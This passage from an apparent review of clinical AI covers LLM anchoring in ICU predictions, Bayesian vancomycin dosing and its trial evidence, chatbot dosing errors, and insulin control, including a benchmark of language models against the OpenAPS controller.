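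Shen and colleagues also argue that the stored hypotheses mislead the models, because Qwen found 35.7% of the useful actions with them and 42.0% without them. But removing the log of critical events also raised the figure to 42.0%, so the hypotheses may not be the cause of the lower score.

Zeng and Zhang (2026) provide better evidence from a controlled experiment in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*. For each of 2,000 intensive care stays, they asked models up to four times in the first 24 hours how likely the patient was to need a ventilator within the next day. They then kept the measurements the same and changed only the previous estimate in the prompt. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points.

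In this experiment, the input already summarised the previous 24 hours of measurements, which covered the patient's whole time in intensive care. An earlier estimate could only repeat part of that information, so a model that gives it extra weight counts the same evidence twice. Bayesian updating also starts from an earlier estimate, but it combines that estimate with evidence the estimate did not already use.

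When the main model was given its own previous estimates, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. Adding a warning that the previous estimates might be inaccurate or out of date reduced their influence but made the predictions slightly worse. The model also responded more strongly to signs of worsening than to matching signs of improvement, so its estimates could lag behind a recovery.

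The effect may be smaller in leading models. Zeng and Zhang used models with 4 to 32 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and their main model was barely better than chance at predicting which patients would need a ventilator. A model that gets little information from the measurements is likely to rely on any number in its prompt.

Two other studies suggest that models often settle on an answer too soon. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) gave six LLMs a triage conversation piece by piece. The models chose an urgency level earlier than expert clinicians and did worse, and they gave the correct level less probability as they received more evidence. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) took cases in which a model had made a wrong diagnosis too early, and gave that model the later evidence without its original answer. The models then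 ranked the correct disease first in 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model.

Models can often reach the right answer if they read the evidence afresh. But a system that starts over every hour loses track of the patient's course, including which treatments staff have already tried. It needs to keep a record of measurements and treatments, separate from its own earlier conclusions.

### Keeping the patient state outside the generated text

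Pissarra and Souza (2026), in *Generated Context versus Governed State*, propose such a memory. An ordinary LLM keeps no record of a patient that a hospital could inspect or correct. They want clinical systems to maintain a permanent, explicit record of what the system believes about the patient. In the notation used earlier for the patient state, the record would hold

*P*(*s*ₜ | all evidence and treatments known by time *τ*).

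The formula has two times because information arrives late. Suppose a blood sample from Monday grows bacteria and the laboratory reports it on Wednesday. The system's estimate of the patient's condition on Monday should change, but an auditor should still be able to see the estimate it held on Tuesday. The system therefore records each correction as a new entry linked to the old one and never overwrites the old one. It also keeps observations, estimates and simulated values separate, so that nobody later mistakes a guess for a measurement. A language model could still read the notes and draft the text.

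Pissarra and Souza argue their case without experiments, and their company, MyndwareMed, builds systems of this kind. Yang, Qiu and colleagues tested a similar idea in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026). Their system, ICUGuardian, divides the work among five LLM agents that share a database. One agent writes a monitoring plan at the start, and the system then locks it. Every hour, another agent updates the measurements, their trends and the list of current treatments, and a program rejects entries that lack a time or have the wrong format. The system stores its past alerts separately from facts about the patient. Fixed rules block a repeated alert unless the patient has got worse.

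Yang and colleagues replayed 100 intensive care stays hour by hour and compared ICUGuardian with single LLM agents that had the same records, most of the same tools and somewhere to keep notes. One task was to detect deterioration in scores that combine several measurements, such as those for organ failure. The single agents, built on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models, caught between 6% and 22% of these events. ICUGuardian, built on the open model Qwen3.5, caught 71%. Without the agent that updates the patient state, it caught 23%.

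GPT-5.5 is newer than the GPT-5.4 tested in RealICU, so a small model upgrade does not seem to solve the problem. However, stronger models have appeared since, and the agents ran at medium reasoning effort with a cap on response length. ICUGuardian also used several LLM calls for work that a single agent otherwise did alone, so extra computation may explain part of its lead.

An ordinary program, a threshold rule that paused for 12 hours after each alert, detected the same kind of deterioration about as well as ICUGuardian. It caught 70% of the events, which is unsurprising because formulas define them. ICUGuardian issued fewer than half as many alerts, 319 compared with 714. It had a larger advantage in anticipating new treatments, such as a ventilator or a transfusion.

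| | New treatments anticipated (of 61) | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules based on guidelines | 49% | 1,285 |
| GPT-5.5 agent | 54% | 483 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent | 62% | 3,253 |
| ICUGuardian | 79% | 271 |

Of ICUGuardian's 271 alerts, 195 had no corresponding treatment among those 61. An alert can be justified even if nobody acted on it, so three physicians reviewed the timing of 46 alerts. They rated it acceptable or better in 83% of their ratings. The median alert came almost five hours before treatment, but part of that lead may be artificial. In two of the three databases, the replay released laboratory results at the time staff took the sample, before clinicians could have seen them. A system that recorded both of Pissarra and Souza's times would avoid this mistake.

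An explicit state does not by itself prevent anchoring. ICU-Evo's memory was also structured, with evidence attached to each hypothesis, but the system still recommended mannitol for a patient with dangerously high sodium. A database makes a wrong interpretation easier to find, but something still has to check it against new measurements. Zeng and Zhang tried an automatic check that let the previous estimate influence the new one only if the patient's breathing measurements had moved clearly in the same direction. Among the predictions that changed, the share that got worse fell from 60% to 47%. But the check allowed the previous estimate to be used only 6% of the time, and the average error was no lower than when the model never used its previous estimates.

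RealICU and the ICUGuardian test both replay old records, so the patient's course never depends on what the model advises. They can't show what would have happened if staff had acted on an alert five hours sooner. The explicit state in ICU-Evo and ICUGuardian describes only the patient's condition so far. Neither system contains a model that calculates how that condition would change under each possible dose.

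## Setting a vancomycin dose for one patient

Hospitals already use models to calculate how a patient will respond to each possible dose of some drugs, including vancomycin. Doctors give this antibiotic for serious infections, including those caused by MRSA, a form of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists many other antibiotics. Too little vancomycin may fail to control the infection, and too much can damage the kidneys. The kidneys also remove the drug from the blood, so two patients on the same dose can have very different amounts of it in their blood. A small mechanistic model can correct for much of this difference after a single measurement of the drug's level in the blood.

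### Clearance and exposure

The simplest such model treats the body as one well-mixed volume, which the drug leaves at a rate proportional to its concentration. Pharmacologists call this a one-compartment model. If *V* is the volume, *C* the concentration and *R* the rate of infusion, then

*V* × d*C*/d*t* = *R* − *CL* × *C*

*CL* is the clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. Under a constant infusion, the concentration rises until the drug leaves as fast as it enters, and then stays at *R* / *CL*. The compartment's volume affects how quickly the concentration settles but not the level it reaches. More accurate vancomycin models add compartments. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study in automated delivery of the drug, uses only one because the simpler equations make the system easier to prove safe.

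Exposure is the area under the curve of concentration against time. Once dosing is steady, it depends on only two numbers:

24-hour exposure = daily dose / clearance

The usual target is 400 to 600 mg·h/L. *Impact of model-informed precision dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion* (Deschepper, 2026) explains that patients with MRSA do better above 400, while kidney injury becomes more common from about 600. These limits are approximate. They assume that 1 mg/L of the drug is enough to stop the bacteria growing. Most hospitals don't routinely test this, and the test can be wrong by a factor of two.

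| Clearance | Exposure on 2,000 mg a day | Daily dose for an exposure of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 L/h | 667 | 1,500 mg |
| 4.5 L/h | 444 | 2,250 mg |
| 6 L/h | 333 | 3,000 mg |

A dose of 2,000 mg a day is too high for the first patient and too low for the third. No other single dose would suit both, because the first needs at most 1,800 mg and the third at least 2,400 mg.

### Estimating one patient's clearance

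The first estimate comes from a population pharmacokinetic model, which researchers fit to vancomycin blood levels from many patients. It gives the typical clearance for a given age, weight and creatinine level (creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly), and how much clearance varies among similar patients.

Suppose the model predicts a clearance of 4.5 L/h for a patient, with a standard deviation of 0.30 on the logarithmic scale, so about two-thirds of similar patients have a clearance between 3.3 and 6.1 L/h. A logarithmic scale suits clearance because clearance can't be negative and differences between patients tend to be proportional. The patient receives 2,000 mg a day by continuous infusion and, once the concentration has settled, the laboratory measures 27.8 mg/L. The measurement has a log error of 0.15, so it will usually be within about 15% of the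 level that the patient's true clearance would produce.

The infusion delivers 2,000 / 24 = 83.3 mg an hour. If the measurement were exact, the clearance would be 83.3 / 27.8 = 3.0 L/h. The program now has two estimates, 4.5 from the population and 3.0 from the blood level, and it weights each by one over its squared error. The blood level gets 1 / 0.15² = 44.4 and the population 1 / 0.30² = 11.1, or 80% and 20% of the total. The combined estimate is

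ln *CL* = 0.8 × ln 3.0 + 0.2 × ln 4.5 = 1.18

which gives a clearance of about 3.25 L/h. An exposure of 500 therefore requires 500 × 3.25, or about 1,630 mg a day.

This is Bayesian updating, which also quantifies the remaining uncertainty. The log standard deviation falls from 0.30 to 0.13. Before the measurement, even the best dose for a typical patient of this description would have had only about a 50% chance of producing an exposure between 400 and 600. The new dose has about an 86% chance, if the model's assumptions are right. With a second measured level, the patient's own data would receive 89% of the weight.

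Many patients receive vancomycin in separate doses, so the concentration rises and falls. The program therefore needs the time of each dose and sample, and it searches for the clearance and volume that best fit both the measured level and the population. Hospitals traditionally measured the trough, the level just before the next dose, and adjusted the dose by rules of thumb. According to *A Free Open-Source Bayesian Vancomycin Dosing App for Adults*, a 2020 US guideline recommends monitoring exposure instead, preferably with Bayesian tools. This method is called model-informed precision dosing. *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* (Esposito, Fainardi and colleagues, 2026), a review, doesn't count the conventional version as AI, because it involves no machine learning.

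### Evidence from randomised trials

Deschepper's report describes a randomised trial of 155 adults on ordinary wards at two Belgian hospitals, in Ghent and Bruges. All received vancomycin by continuous infusion, with starting doses from the hospital's guidelines. For half, pharmacists then entered each measured level into a Bayesian program made by InsightRX and passed its recommended dose to the doctor. For the rest, staff adjusted the dose to bring the level into the hospital's usual range.

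Between 48 and 72 hours after treatment started, 72.4% of patients dosed with the program were within the target exposure, compared with 47.3% of those dosed without it. Over the whole treatment, patients dosed with the program were on target 70% of the time, compared with 43% for the others. Their doses were changed less often (1.4 times on average, compared with 2.1), but both groups needed about the same number of blood samples.

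Part of this advantage came from the target rather than the calculation. Under continuous infusion, 24-hour exposure is 24 times the blood level. In Ghent, standard care aimed for 25–30 mg/L in most patients, which is an exposure of 600–720 mg·h/L. Staff who hit that range would have missed the trial's target. The hospitals aimed for 20–25 mg/L in other patients, and in those patients the program made little difference.

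| Level that standard care aimed for | Equivalent exposure | On target with standard care | On target with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25 mg/L | 480–600 | 61.3% | 68.4% |
| 25–30 mg/L | 600–720 | 37.2% | 76.3% |

The subgroups are small, and the researchers had not planned this comparison. But in Bruges, where everyone in standard care had the lower target, 73.3% of patients reached the trial's target without the program and 73.7% with it. A hospital that uses continuous infusion might therefore gain much of the benefit without software by lowering its target range.

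The trial found no reduction in kidney injury, which seven patients (9.1%) in each group developed. The plausible range for the difference ran from 9 percentage points lower to 8 higher. By the usual standards, a trial would need roughly 2,400 patients to detect a one-third fall from 9.1%. The researchers deliberately did not compare other clinical outcomes because the patients' illnesses varied so much.

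A second Belgian trial, BENEFICIAL, tested a bedside dosing calculator in severely ill newborns and children. The EU Clinical Trials Register lists 332 participants. The Belgian Health Care Knowledge Centre funded the trial, according to *A Multicentric, Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial* (De Cock, 2025). Deschepper reports that the results on target attainment were similar to those in adults, and that kidney injury was less common with the calculator, though not significantly.

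### Evidence from other studies

The claim that exposure-based dosing protects the kidneys rests mainly on non-randomised comparisons. *Augmented Renal Clearance in Severe Infections*, a review, cites a prospective study in which patients dosed by exposure had less kidney damage, fewer blood samples and shorter treatment than patients dosed by trough. The review also notes that the old trough target of 15–20 mg/L often meant more exposure than patients needed. As in Ghent, the benefit may therefore have come largely from aiming for lower exposure.

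Results in newborns are weaker. *Model-informed precision dosing of vancomycin and amikacin in critically ill neonates* (Kucukyildiz, Kasikci and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 babies treated before a Turkish unit adopted the InsightRX program with 31 treated afterwards. The share on target for vancomycin rose from 1 in 26 to 5 in 30, which could be chance, and the babies' outcomes did not improve. Staff usually measured the first blood level on the fourth or fifth day, so until then the program had no level to use in adjusting the dose.

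*A prospective feasibility study evaluating the implementation of model-informed precision dosing* (Bayraktar, Kaşıkcı and colleagues, 2026), a study of 41 children in intensive care, can't show whether this dosing method helps. The researchers moved children into the comparison group if the dosing program had recommended the standard dose throughout, so the final groups differed in more than how staff chose the dose.

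There is good evidence that these programs bring more patients into the target range, at least where usual practice misses it. No trial has yet shown that they prevent kidney injury or deaths.

### When the population model does not fit

Some severely ill patients clear vancomycin unusually fast. Suppose the patient in the worked example had a true clearance of 9 L/h, twice the population estimate. On 2,000 mg a day, the blood level would be 9.3 mg/L, and the program would estimate a clearance of 7.8 L/h. Its recommended dose would produce an exposure of 435, which is still on target because the program gives most of the weight to the blood level.

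If the researchers had built the model from a more uniform group of patients, with a log standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.30, it would understate how much patients vary. The program would then give the population and the blood level equal weight, estimate a clearance of 6.4 L/h, and recommend a harmfully low dose that produces an exposure of only 354.

Hospitals can choose from more than 70 published vancomycin models. *Subgroup-based model selection to improve the prediction of vancomycin concentrations* (Laas, Metsvaht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on intensive care patients in Tartu, Estonia, without giving the models any measured blood levels. The average error ranged from 26% for the best model to 120% for the worst. The researchers built a decision tree that chose one of three models according to the patient's kidney function and the day of treatment. In new patients,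 it reduced the average error only from 30.2% to 28.4%, and its predictions were slightly more biased. When the researchers also supplied two earlier blood levels, the error in predicting the third was about 19%. Avoiding a bad model makes a large difference, but after that, measuring the patient's blood levels seems to improve predictions more than refining the choice of model.

InsightRX has far more data. In *Development and Evaluation of a Vancomycin Pharmacokinetic Model Selection Algorithm* (Hughes, Faldasz and colleagues, 2026), its researchers divided 384,876 patients into 129 groups by age, sex, body mass index and creatinine. Each of seven models predicted best in at least one group. An algorithm that picks the model by group did better than simpler selection rules on nearly every measure in another 144,811 patients. When two models were about equally biased, the researchers preferred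 the one that overestimated clearance. Such a model recommends higher doses, so the algorithm reflects a judgement that underdosing is worse than overdosing.

*Improved Vancomycin Target Attainment Following a Quasi-Experimental Change in Pharmacokinetic Model* (Hughes, Tong and Hughes, 2025) compares results before and after 16 US health systems changed the program's default model, covering about 51,000 patients. The share of patients on target rose from 46.5% to 51.1%, and the median time to reach the target fell from 48 to 28 hours. Severe kidney injury also rose, from 1.75% to 2.03%, or one extra case for every 358 patients, though other changes over the same period could explain this. The researchers, all InsightRX employees, weighed the extra cases against an expected fall in deaths of one for every 130 patients. They did not observe this fall but calculated it from an older study of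 patients with MRSA in the blood. Many people receive vancomycin for milder or merely suspected infections.

Clearance can change during treatment too. If kidney failure halved clearance in the patient on 1,630 mg a day, exposure would climb towards 1,000. The program would detect the change only after a new blood level or a rise in creatinine, which lags behind the kidney damage.

Wrong inputs cause similar failures. In one case in the Ghent trial, the program's data wrongly showed that the infusion had stopped for several hours between two doses. This gap seemed to explain the patient's low level, so the program advised no change, and by the third day the level was only 11.8 mg/L. In other cases staff used an old body weight, forgot to enter a level, or drew blood from the side where the vancomycin was being infused. A program can compare a level with its prediction and flag a poor fit,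 as InsightRX's does, but the flag doesn't show whether the cause is the patient, the model or the data entry.

Machine learning offers another way to fit unusual patients. *Nephrocast-V*, a deep learning model trained on hospital records, predicted trough levels two days ahead about as well as a pharmacist with Bayesian software. Another machine learning model, built for intensive care, had an average error of 36% in 2,283 patients from outside the original group, according to a summary of the study on IVTEAM, a website on intravenous therapy. That error is large but significantly smaller than a classic pharmacokinetic model's. Using such models to choose a dose is riskier than using them to forecast, because of confounding. If doctors give 1,500 mg to patients who clear 3 L/h and 3,000 mg to those who clear 6 L/h, both groups have an exposure of 500, and a model trained only on doses and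 levels could predict that doubling the dose has no effect. Creatinine readings only partly correct this. A mechanistic equation avoids the problem because the effect of the dose is built in.

### Language models on dosing questions

Language models now have little trouble with simple dose arithmetic. Harp summarises a study in which ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3 calculated children's doses faster and more accurately than 101 experienced nurses. The questions in that study included everything needed for the calculation. Choosing a dose for a patient with failing kidneys also requires the patient's clearance of the drug, which is not recorded in the chart.

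*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six free chatbots on dosing two other antibiotics, cefepime and meropenem, for three hypothetical patients with kidney injury, two of them children on continuous dialysis. On average, the recommended doses agreed with the researchers' reading of the literature 63% of the time, ranging from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence. When one user asked ChatGPT the same question three times, the highest daily dose it recommended was on average more than five times the lowest.

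The chatbots that used pharmacokinetic equations most often did not perform best. ChatGPT used them in 83% of its answers and agreed with the literature half the time, while OpenEvidence never used them and looked up published doses instead. This is partly because of how the study defined a right answer. Experts disagree about how to dose these patients, and the references also differ. Claude's doses matched the literature 69% of the time but matched Lexicomp, a standard hospital drug reference, only 28% of the time.

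One answer from Claude shows how hard such calculations are to check. For a 10 kg toddler, it correctly worked out that dialysis would clear about 1.39 litres an hour, then recommended 320–400 mg of meropenem a day and described this as 13–17 mg/kg an hour, when the correct figure is 1.3–1.7. It had apparently calculated the hourly dose for the whole child and attached the wrong unit. A nurse who followed the hourly figure could give a tenfold overdose. Hambrick and colleagues also judged the daily dose far too low, since the literature supports 800–1,200 mg. The daily dose does have some basis, because replacing only what dialysis removes would take about 270 mg a day (1.39 × 8 × 24) at 8 mg/L, the stricter of the two targets in the question. The rest of the recommended dose was a small allowance for what the child's own body would clear, and only someone who knew her true clearance could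 tell whether it was enough.

The researchers ran these tests between July and September 2025 on free versions such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so current models may do considerably better. More importantly, none of the three patients had a measured drug level, so the study didn't test whether a language model can learn from one patient's response, which is the main strength of the Bayesian method.

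### Language models joined to a dosing program

*Leveraging ChatGPT for Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring* (2026) used 1,000 simulated patients. All were described as 60-year-old men weighing 70 kg with the same creatinine, and they differed only in how their bodies handled the drug. A conventional Bayesian program, rather than the language model, estimated each patient's clearance from three vancomycin blood levels. The researchers then gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the estimate and the formula for exposure, and instructed it to choose a dose.

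The share of patients on target rose from 25.5% on the original fixed dose to 71.5% on the new one. The language model had calculated that 98.8% would be on target. The result fell short because the researchers deliberately generated the patients with one population model and estimated their clearance with another. The same mismatch occurs in real hospitals, where nobody knows the true model. Of the 285 patients who missed the target, 280 had too much exposure, mostly because the Bayesian program had overestimated their clearance.

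So the simulation mainly demonstrates Bayesian dosing and how a mismatched model affects it. The language model only had to multiply the clearance by 500 and divide by two to get each of the two daily doses. A spreadsheet does that and gives the same answer every time, whereas GPT-4o mini's answers varied between runs, though less when the researchers reduced the randomness of its output. The researchers did not compare the results with those of a dosing program working alone.

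A Malaysian study gave the language model a larger role. Apolitical, a website for public servants, describes TDM-AID, which combines a conventional vancomycin calculator with a language model that interprets the results. Two pharmacists scored its output on 30 past cases from one hospital. The calculator made no errors. The parts that depended on the language model scored a median of 83% for clinical judgement and 58% for predicting future levels, and the system never gave proper advice on when to take the next blood sample. In 17% of cases, it recommended a dose above a safety threshold that the researchers had set in advance, which an ordinary program could have enforced with a single rule.

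This evidence is thin because it comes from three hypothetical patients, a simulation and 30 old cases, and most of the models tested were small, free or already dated. None of the studies compared a pharmacist using a Bayesian program with a language model using the same program, and none followed real patients whose doses a language model had helped to set.

### What is left for the language model

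InsightRX, which sells Bayesian dosing software, argues in *From Chatbots to Bedside-Ready AI Systems* that Bayesian updating is "currently not possible using any chatbot" and that better language models won't solve the problem. This claim is too strong, because a language model with access to a programming tool can write and run the few lines of code needed for the update above. A separate program is still safer because it uses the same population model every time. The choice of population model matters more than the arithmetic, given that errors in the Tartu comparison ranged from 26% to 120%.

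In *The Future of Pharmacy*, the company limits the language model to breaking down the question, calling the dosing program and explaining the result. That could be useful, because few hospital staff know how to use these programs. In the Ghent trial, the first dose could not be individualised because no pharmacist was available around the clock to run the calculation. However, a dosing program connected to the patient record could also run it without a language model.

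Language models have a clearer advantage where the necessary information is in free text. A nurse might note that the infusion stopped while the patient went for a scan, or that the blood was drawn from the wrong line. A language model could flag such notes for someone to confirm before the program ran, which could prevent some of the errors seen in the Ghent trial. It would need to read doses and times more reliably than the assistant at Duke that misread doses in clinical notes. A misread dose or time would be harder to catch than an arithmetic error, because the program would use it to calculate a precise and plausible dose.

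A dosing program also can't determine whether the patient still needs vancomycin. In the Ghent trial, 78 of the 155 patients stopped because their doctors changed the antibiotics, and another 18 because cultures had grown no relevant bacteria or only contaminants. These decisions depend on laboratory reports, allergies, guidelines and the doctor's reasons for starting treatment, most of which are in writing. For a patient who could safely stop on the second day, a prompt to review the culture results would help more than a better estimate of clearance.

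## Controlling insulin in type 1 diabetes

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system has destroyed the cells of the pancreas that make insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. Patients therefore have to adjust their insulin doses from hour to hour, for life. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels over years and can lead to ketoacidosis within a day. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can cause confusion, seizures and occasionally death. Automatic controllers already do much of this dosing for many patients, so a language model proposed for the job can be compared with a working device.

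### Why insulin is hard to dose

An insulin pump delivers a slow background flow of insulin, called basal insulin, through a small tube under the skin. It also gives larger single doses, called boluses, for meals and high glucose readings. A separate sensor estimates glucose every five minutes.

Insulin from a pump takes effect slowly and keeps working for hours, so each new dose has to allow for earlier ones. Insulin on board is the part of those earlier doses that is still active. The usual formula for correcting a high reading, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DiabAgent*, use for one of their comparisons, is

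correction dose = (glucose − target) / sensitivity − insulin on board

Sensitivity is the fall in glucose that one unit of insulin causes. Suppose a patient's glucose is 220 mg/dL, the target is 110, one unit lowers glucose by 50, and 1.5 units from an earlier dose are still active. The formula gives 2.2 − 1.5 = 0.7 units. A controller that ignored the active insulin would deliver 2.2 units. Together with the 1.5 still active, that would lower glucose by 185, to a dangerous 35 mg/dL.

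For a meal, the formula adds the grams of carbohydrate divided by the carbohydrate ratio, which is the number of grams that one unit covers. This ratio ranged from 4.6 to 21.1 in 100 simulated adults designed to resemble real patients (Cobelli, 2022), so a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate would require 13 units in one of these adults and less than 3 in another.

The right dose for one person also changes over time. Exercise increases sensitivity to insulin, illness often reduces it, and many people's glucose rises before breakfast. In the equations for the patient state, an unreported snack is part of *w*ₜ, the sensor's error is *v*ₜ, and the parameters *θ* drift.

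Glucose readings can stay high after a bolus for several reasons, each needing a different response. The patient may have eaten something or be falling ill, and if so needs more insulin. The sensor may be reading too high, in which case more insulin would be dangerous and the patient should check with a finger-prick test. Or the insulin may be leaking out at the skin, and the patient has to replace the infusion set, the tube and needle that carry it.

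### How an automated controller works

OpenAPS is an open-source insulin controller that people with diabetes first built for themselves. It reads the latest sensor values and the pump's record of past doses, calculates how much insulin is still active, and forecasts where glucose will settle. For example, if glucose is 160 mg/dL and the one unit still active will lower it by 50, the forecast is 110. That is the target, so the controller adds no extra insulin even though the current reading is high.

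The forecast also accounts for recent prediction errors. When glucose has fallen less than expected from the active insulin, the calculation assumes that unreported food caused the difference and that the effect will last for a while. If the forecast is above target, the controller raises the basal rate for a short period or gives a small bolus. If the forecast is below target, the controller cuts the basal rate. The calculation repeats with each new reading. Insulin can't be removed once it has been delivered, so small doses and frequent checks limit the harm from a bad forecast.

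Separate rules limit what the pump will deliver. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) describes two such rules. One caps the total insulin on board and cuts any bolus that would exceed that cap. The other blocks everything except basal insulin when glucose is near or below 100 mg/dL and falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute. In the commercial Omnipod 5, according to Innolitics, the patient gets no more than the preprogrammed basal rate if the controller receives no sensor data for 20 minutes. The user can also select an activity setting, which reduces insulin and raises the target to 150 mg/dL. Rules like these are a few lines of ordinary code and work the same way whatever program proposed the dose.

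Isaacs (2026) explains in *Diabetes Dialogue* that current systems still rely on users to announce meals and exercise. By the time a sensor shows that someone has eaten, glucose is often rising faster than new insulin can act. Engineers call such a system a hybrid closed loop because it adjusts background insulin automatically but needs the user's input at meals.

### Trials in patients

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) reports the main trial of Control-IQ, a controller from Tandem Diabetes Care. The trial randomly assigned 112 patients to the controller and 56 to a sensor and a pump without automatic dosing, so the comparison isolates the effect of the automation. Patients with the controller kept their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 71% of the time over six months, up from 61% beforehand. The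 other group stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL also fell, by about 13 minutes a day. Nobody in either group had a serious hypoglycaemic event, but one patient with the controller had an episode of ketoacidosis.

Later trials found benefits of about the same size. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools seven randomised trials of Control-IQ and reports a gain in time in range of 11.75 points, but no clear decrease in daytime lows. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a trial in 102 children aged two to five, in which the gain was 12.4 points.

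Developers are now trying to remove the need for meal announcements. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reviews the first human trial of MiniMed Vivera, a new algorithm that needs only the patient's total daily dose to start. The 24 adults in the trial spent 82.3% of the time in range when they announced every meal and 73.8% when they announced none, a difference of about two hours a day. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed at 0.2–0.3% throughout. These patients already had unusually good control, with about 83% of time in range on the existing MiniMed system, so the results may not apply to people with poorer control.

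Isaacs also reports new standards for fully closed-loop systems, which must work without mandatory announcements. The lowest class requires more than 50% of time in a tighter range, 70 to 140 mg/dL, and the highest requires more than 90%. All classes require less than 1% of time below 54 mg/dL. The standards also cover quality of life and diabetes distress, partly to discourage trials that enrol only very engaged people on low-carbohydrate diets. Neural-network controllers are already in phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually precede approval, so a language model would have to compete with these as well as with today's devices.

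### The UVA/Padova simulator and the US device rules

Engineers test a controller on simulated patients before anyone wears it. The best-known simulator comes from the universities of Virginia and Padua. Its equations describe how the gut absorbs a meal, how insulin enters the blood from under the skin, and how both affect glucose. The simulator also includes sensor and pump errors. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a review, reports that the FDA accepted it in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. The simulator has 300 virtual patients, whose parameters researchers drew from distributions that describe the real population. Simulating one patient for a day takes less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so an engineer can test a new algorithm on all 300 for a simulated day in ten minutes.

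Simulation is most useful for dangerous events that researchers can't ethically arrange in a person. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* gives lost sensor data, large calibration errors, failed communication and unannounced meals as examples. But *Diabetes Technology* notes that good results in simulation don't guarantee good results in patients, and the history of the UVA/Padova simulator shows why. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the simulator left out changes in insulin sensitivity during the day until the version published in 2018, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and dinner. An earlier revision used new studies in people to change how the model behaves at low glucose (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014, *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*). The simulator also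 lacks the effects of exercise, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*.

Another group built a simulator that includes exercise and matched real patients to virtual twins by weight and daily insulin. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports no significant difference between patients and twins when both had the same controller, meals and exercise. But the comparison included only about 20 real patients, so it could have missed a fairly large difference.

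For US approval, the developer must also have evidence from people and from the hardware. Tandem applied for Control-IQ in July 2019 and the FDA authorised it that December, creating a new category of device. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires developers in this category to supply clinical data from the kinds of patient who will use the controller and a study showing that those people can operate it safely. Laboratory tests must show that treatment stays safe when the connection to the sensor or pump fails, and that the controller handles and records events, such as a blocked tube, that occur while the connection is down. Developers must also link every known hazard to a safeguard and show that the safeguard works in the final design. The FDA can require further data collection after the product goes on sale.

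The rule does not mention simulation. In practice, simulation helps a developer discard bad algorithms and justify a first trial in people, bench tests check the hardware and software, and trials show how well the whole device works. Later products can follow the same route, and the FDA (2025) has cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm under the same rule. Authorised systems still carry risk. Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller* reports that when the FDA authorised Control-IQ, it warned that the system could still miscalculate or delay a dose.

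### DiabAgent: a language model in control

Li and colleagues built a simulator and had general language models control the insulin pump in it. They turned 32 difficult scenarios into 212 tasks, each following one simulated patient for 72 hours. The scenarios include meals that patients skip after taking insulin for them, long exercise without food, leaking infusion sites and faulty sensors. In the main test, nobody told the agent about meals, exercise or illness.

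At each decision, the agent receives the sensor readings, the pump's records, its own notes, and estimates of how much insulin and carbohydrate are still active. It picks one action, such as giving a bolus, changing the basal rate, doing a finger-prick test, giving the patient sugar, replacing the infusion set, or waiting. It makes a decision every hour, and up to six more a day when something unexpected happens.

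The score combines three things that matter to patients:

score = 0.50 × *T* + 0.35 × 100 (1 − *B* / 15) + 0.15 × 100 (108 − *σ*) / 90

*T* is the percentage of time with true glucose between 72 and 144 mg/dL, *B* is the percentage below 70, and *σ* is the standard deviation of glucose in mg/dL. Each of the three parts must lie between 0 and 100. Ignoring effects on variability, moving 1% of the time from the target range to high glucose lowers the score by half a point, and moving it to low glucose lowers the score by about 2.8 points. Lows should carry the larger penalty, but the hypoglycaemia term doesn't distinguish between 65 mg/dL, which a glass of juice will fix, and 35 mg/dL, which may be an emergency.

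| Controller | Decides every | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 minutes | 73.5 |
| OpenAPS | 15 minutes | 71.2 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 60 minutes | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 60 minutes | 68.6 |
| OpenAPS | 30 minutes | 68.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60 minutes | 67.2 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 60 minutes | 66.3 |
| OpenAPS | 60 minutes | 63.2 |

All five language models beat OpenAPS when both decided hourly, and Claude also beat it when OpenAPS decided four times as often. Most of Claude's 2.3-point lead came from keeping glucose in range 54.6% of the time, compared with 51.6% for OpenAPS. Lows were rare for both, at roughly 0.4% and 0.5% of the time. The new standards for fully closed-loop systems start at 50% of time in a nearly identical range, so both would be near the bottom of the scale if they achieved the same results in real patients on ordinary days.

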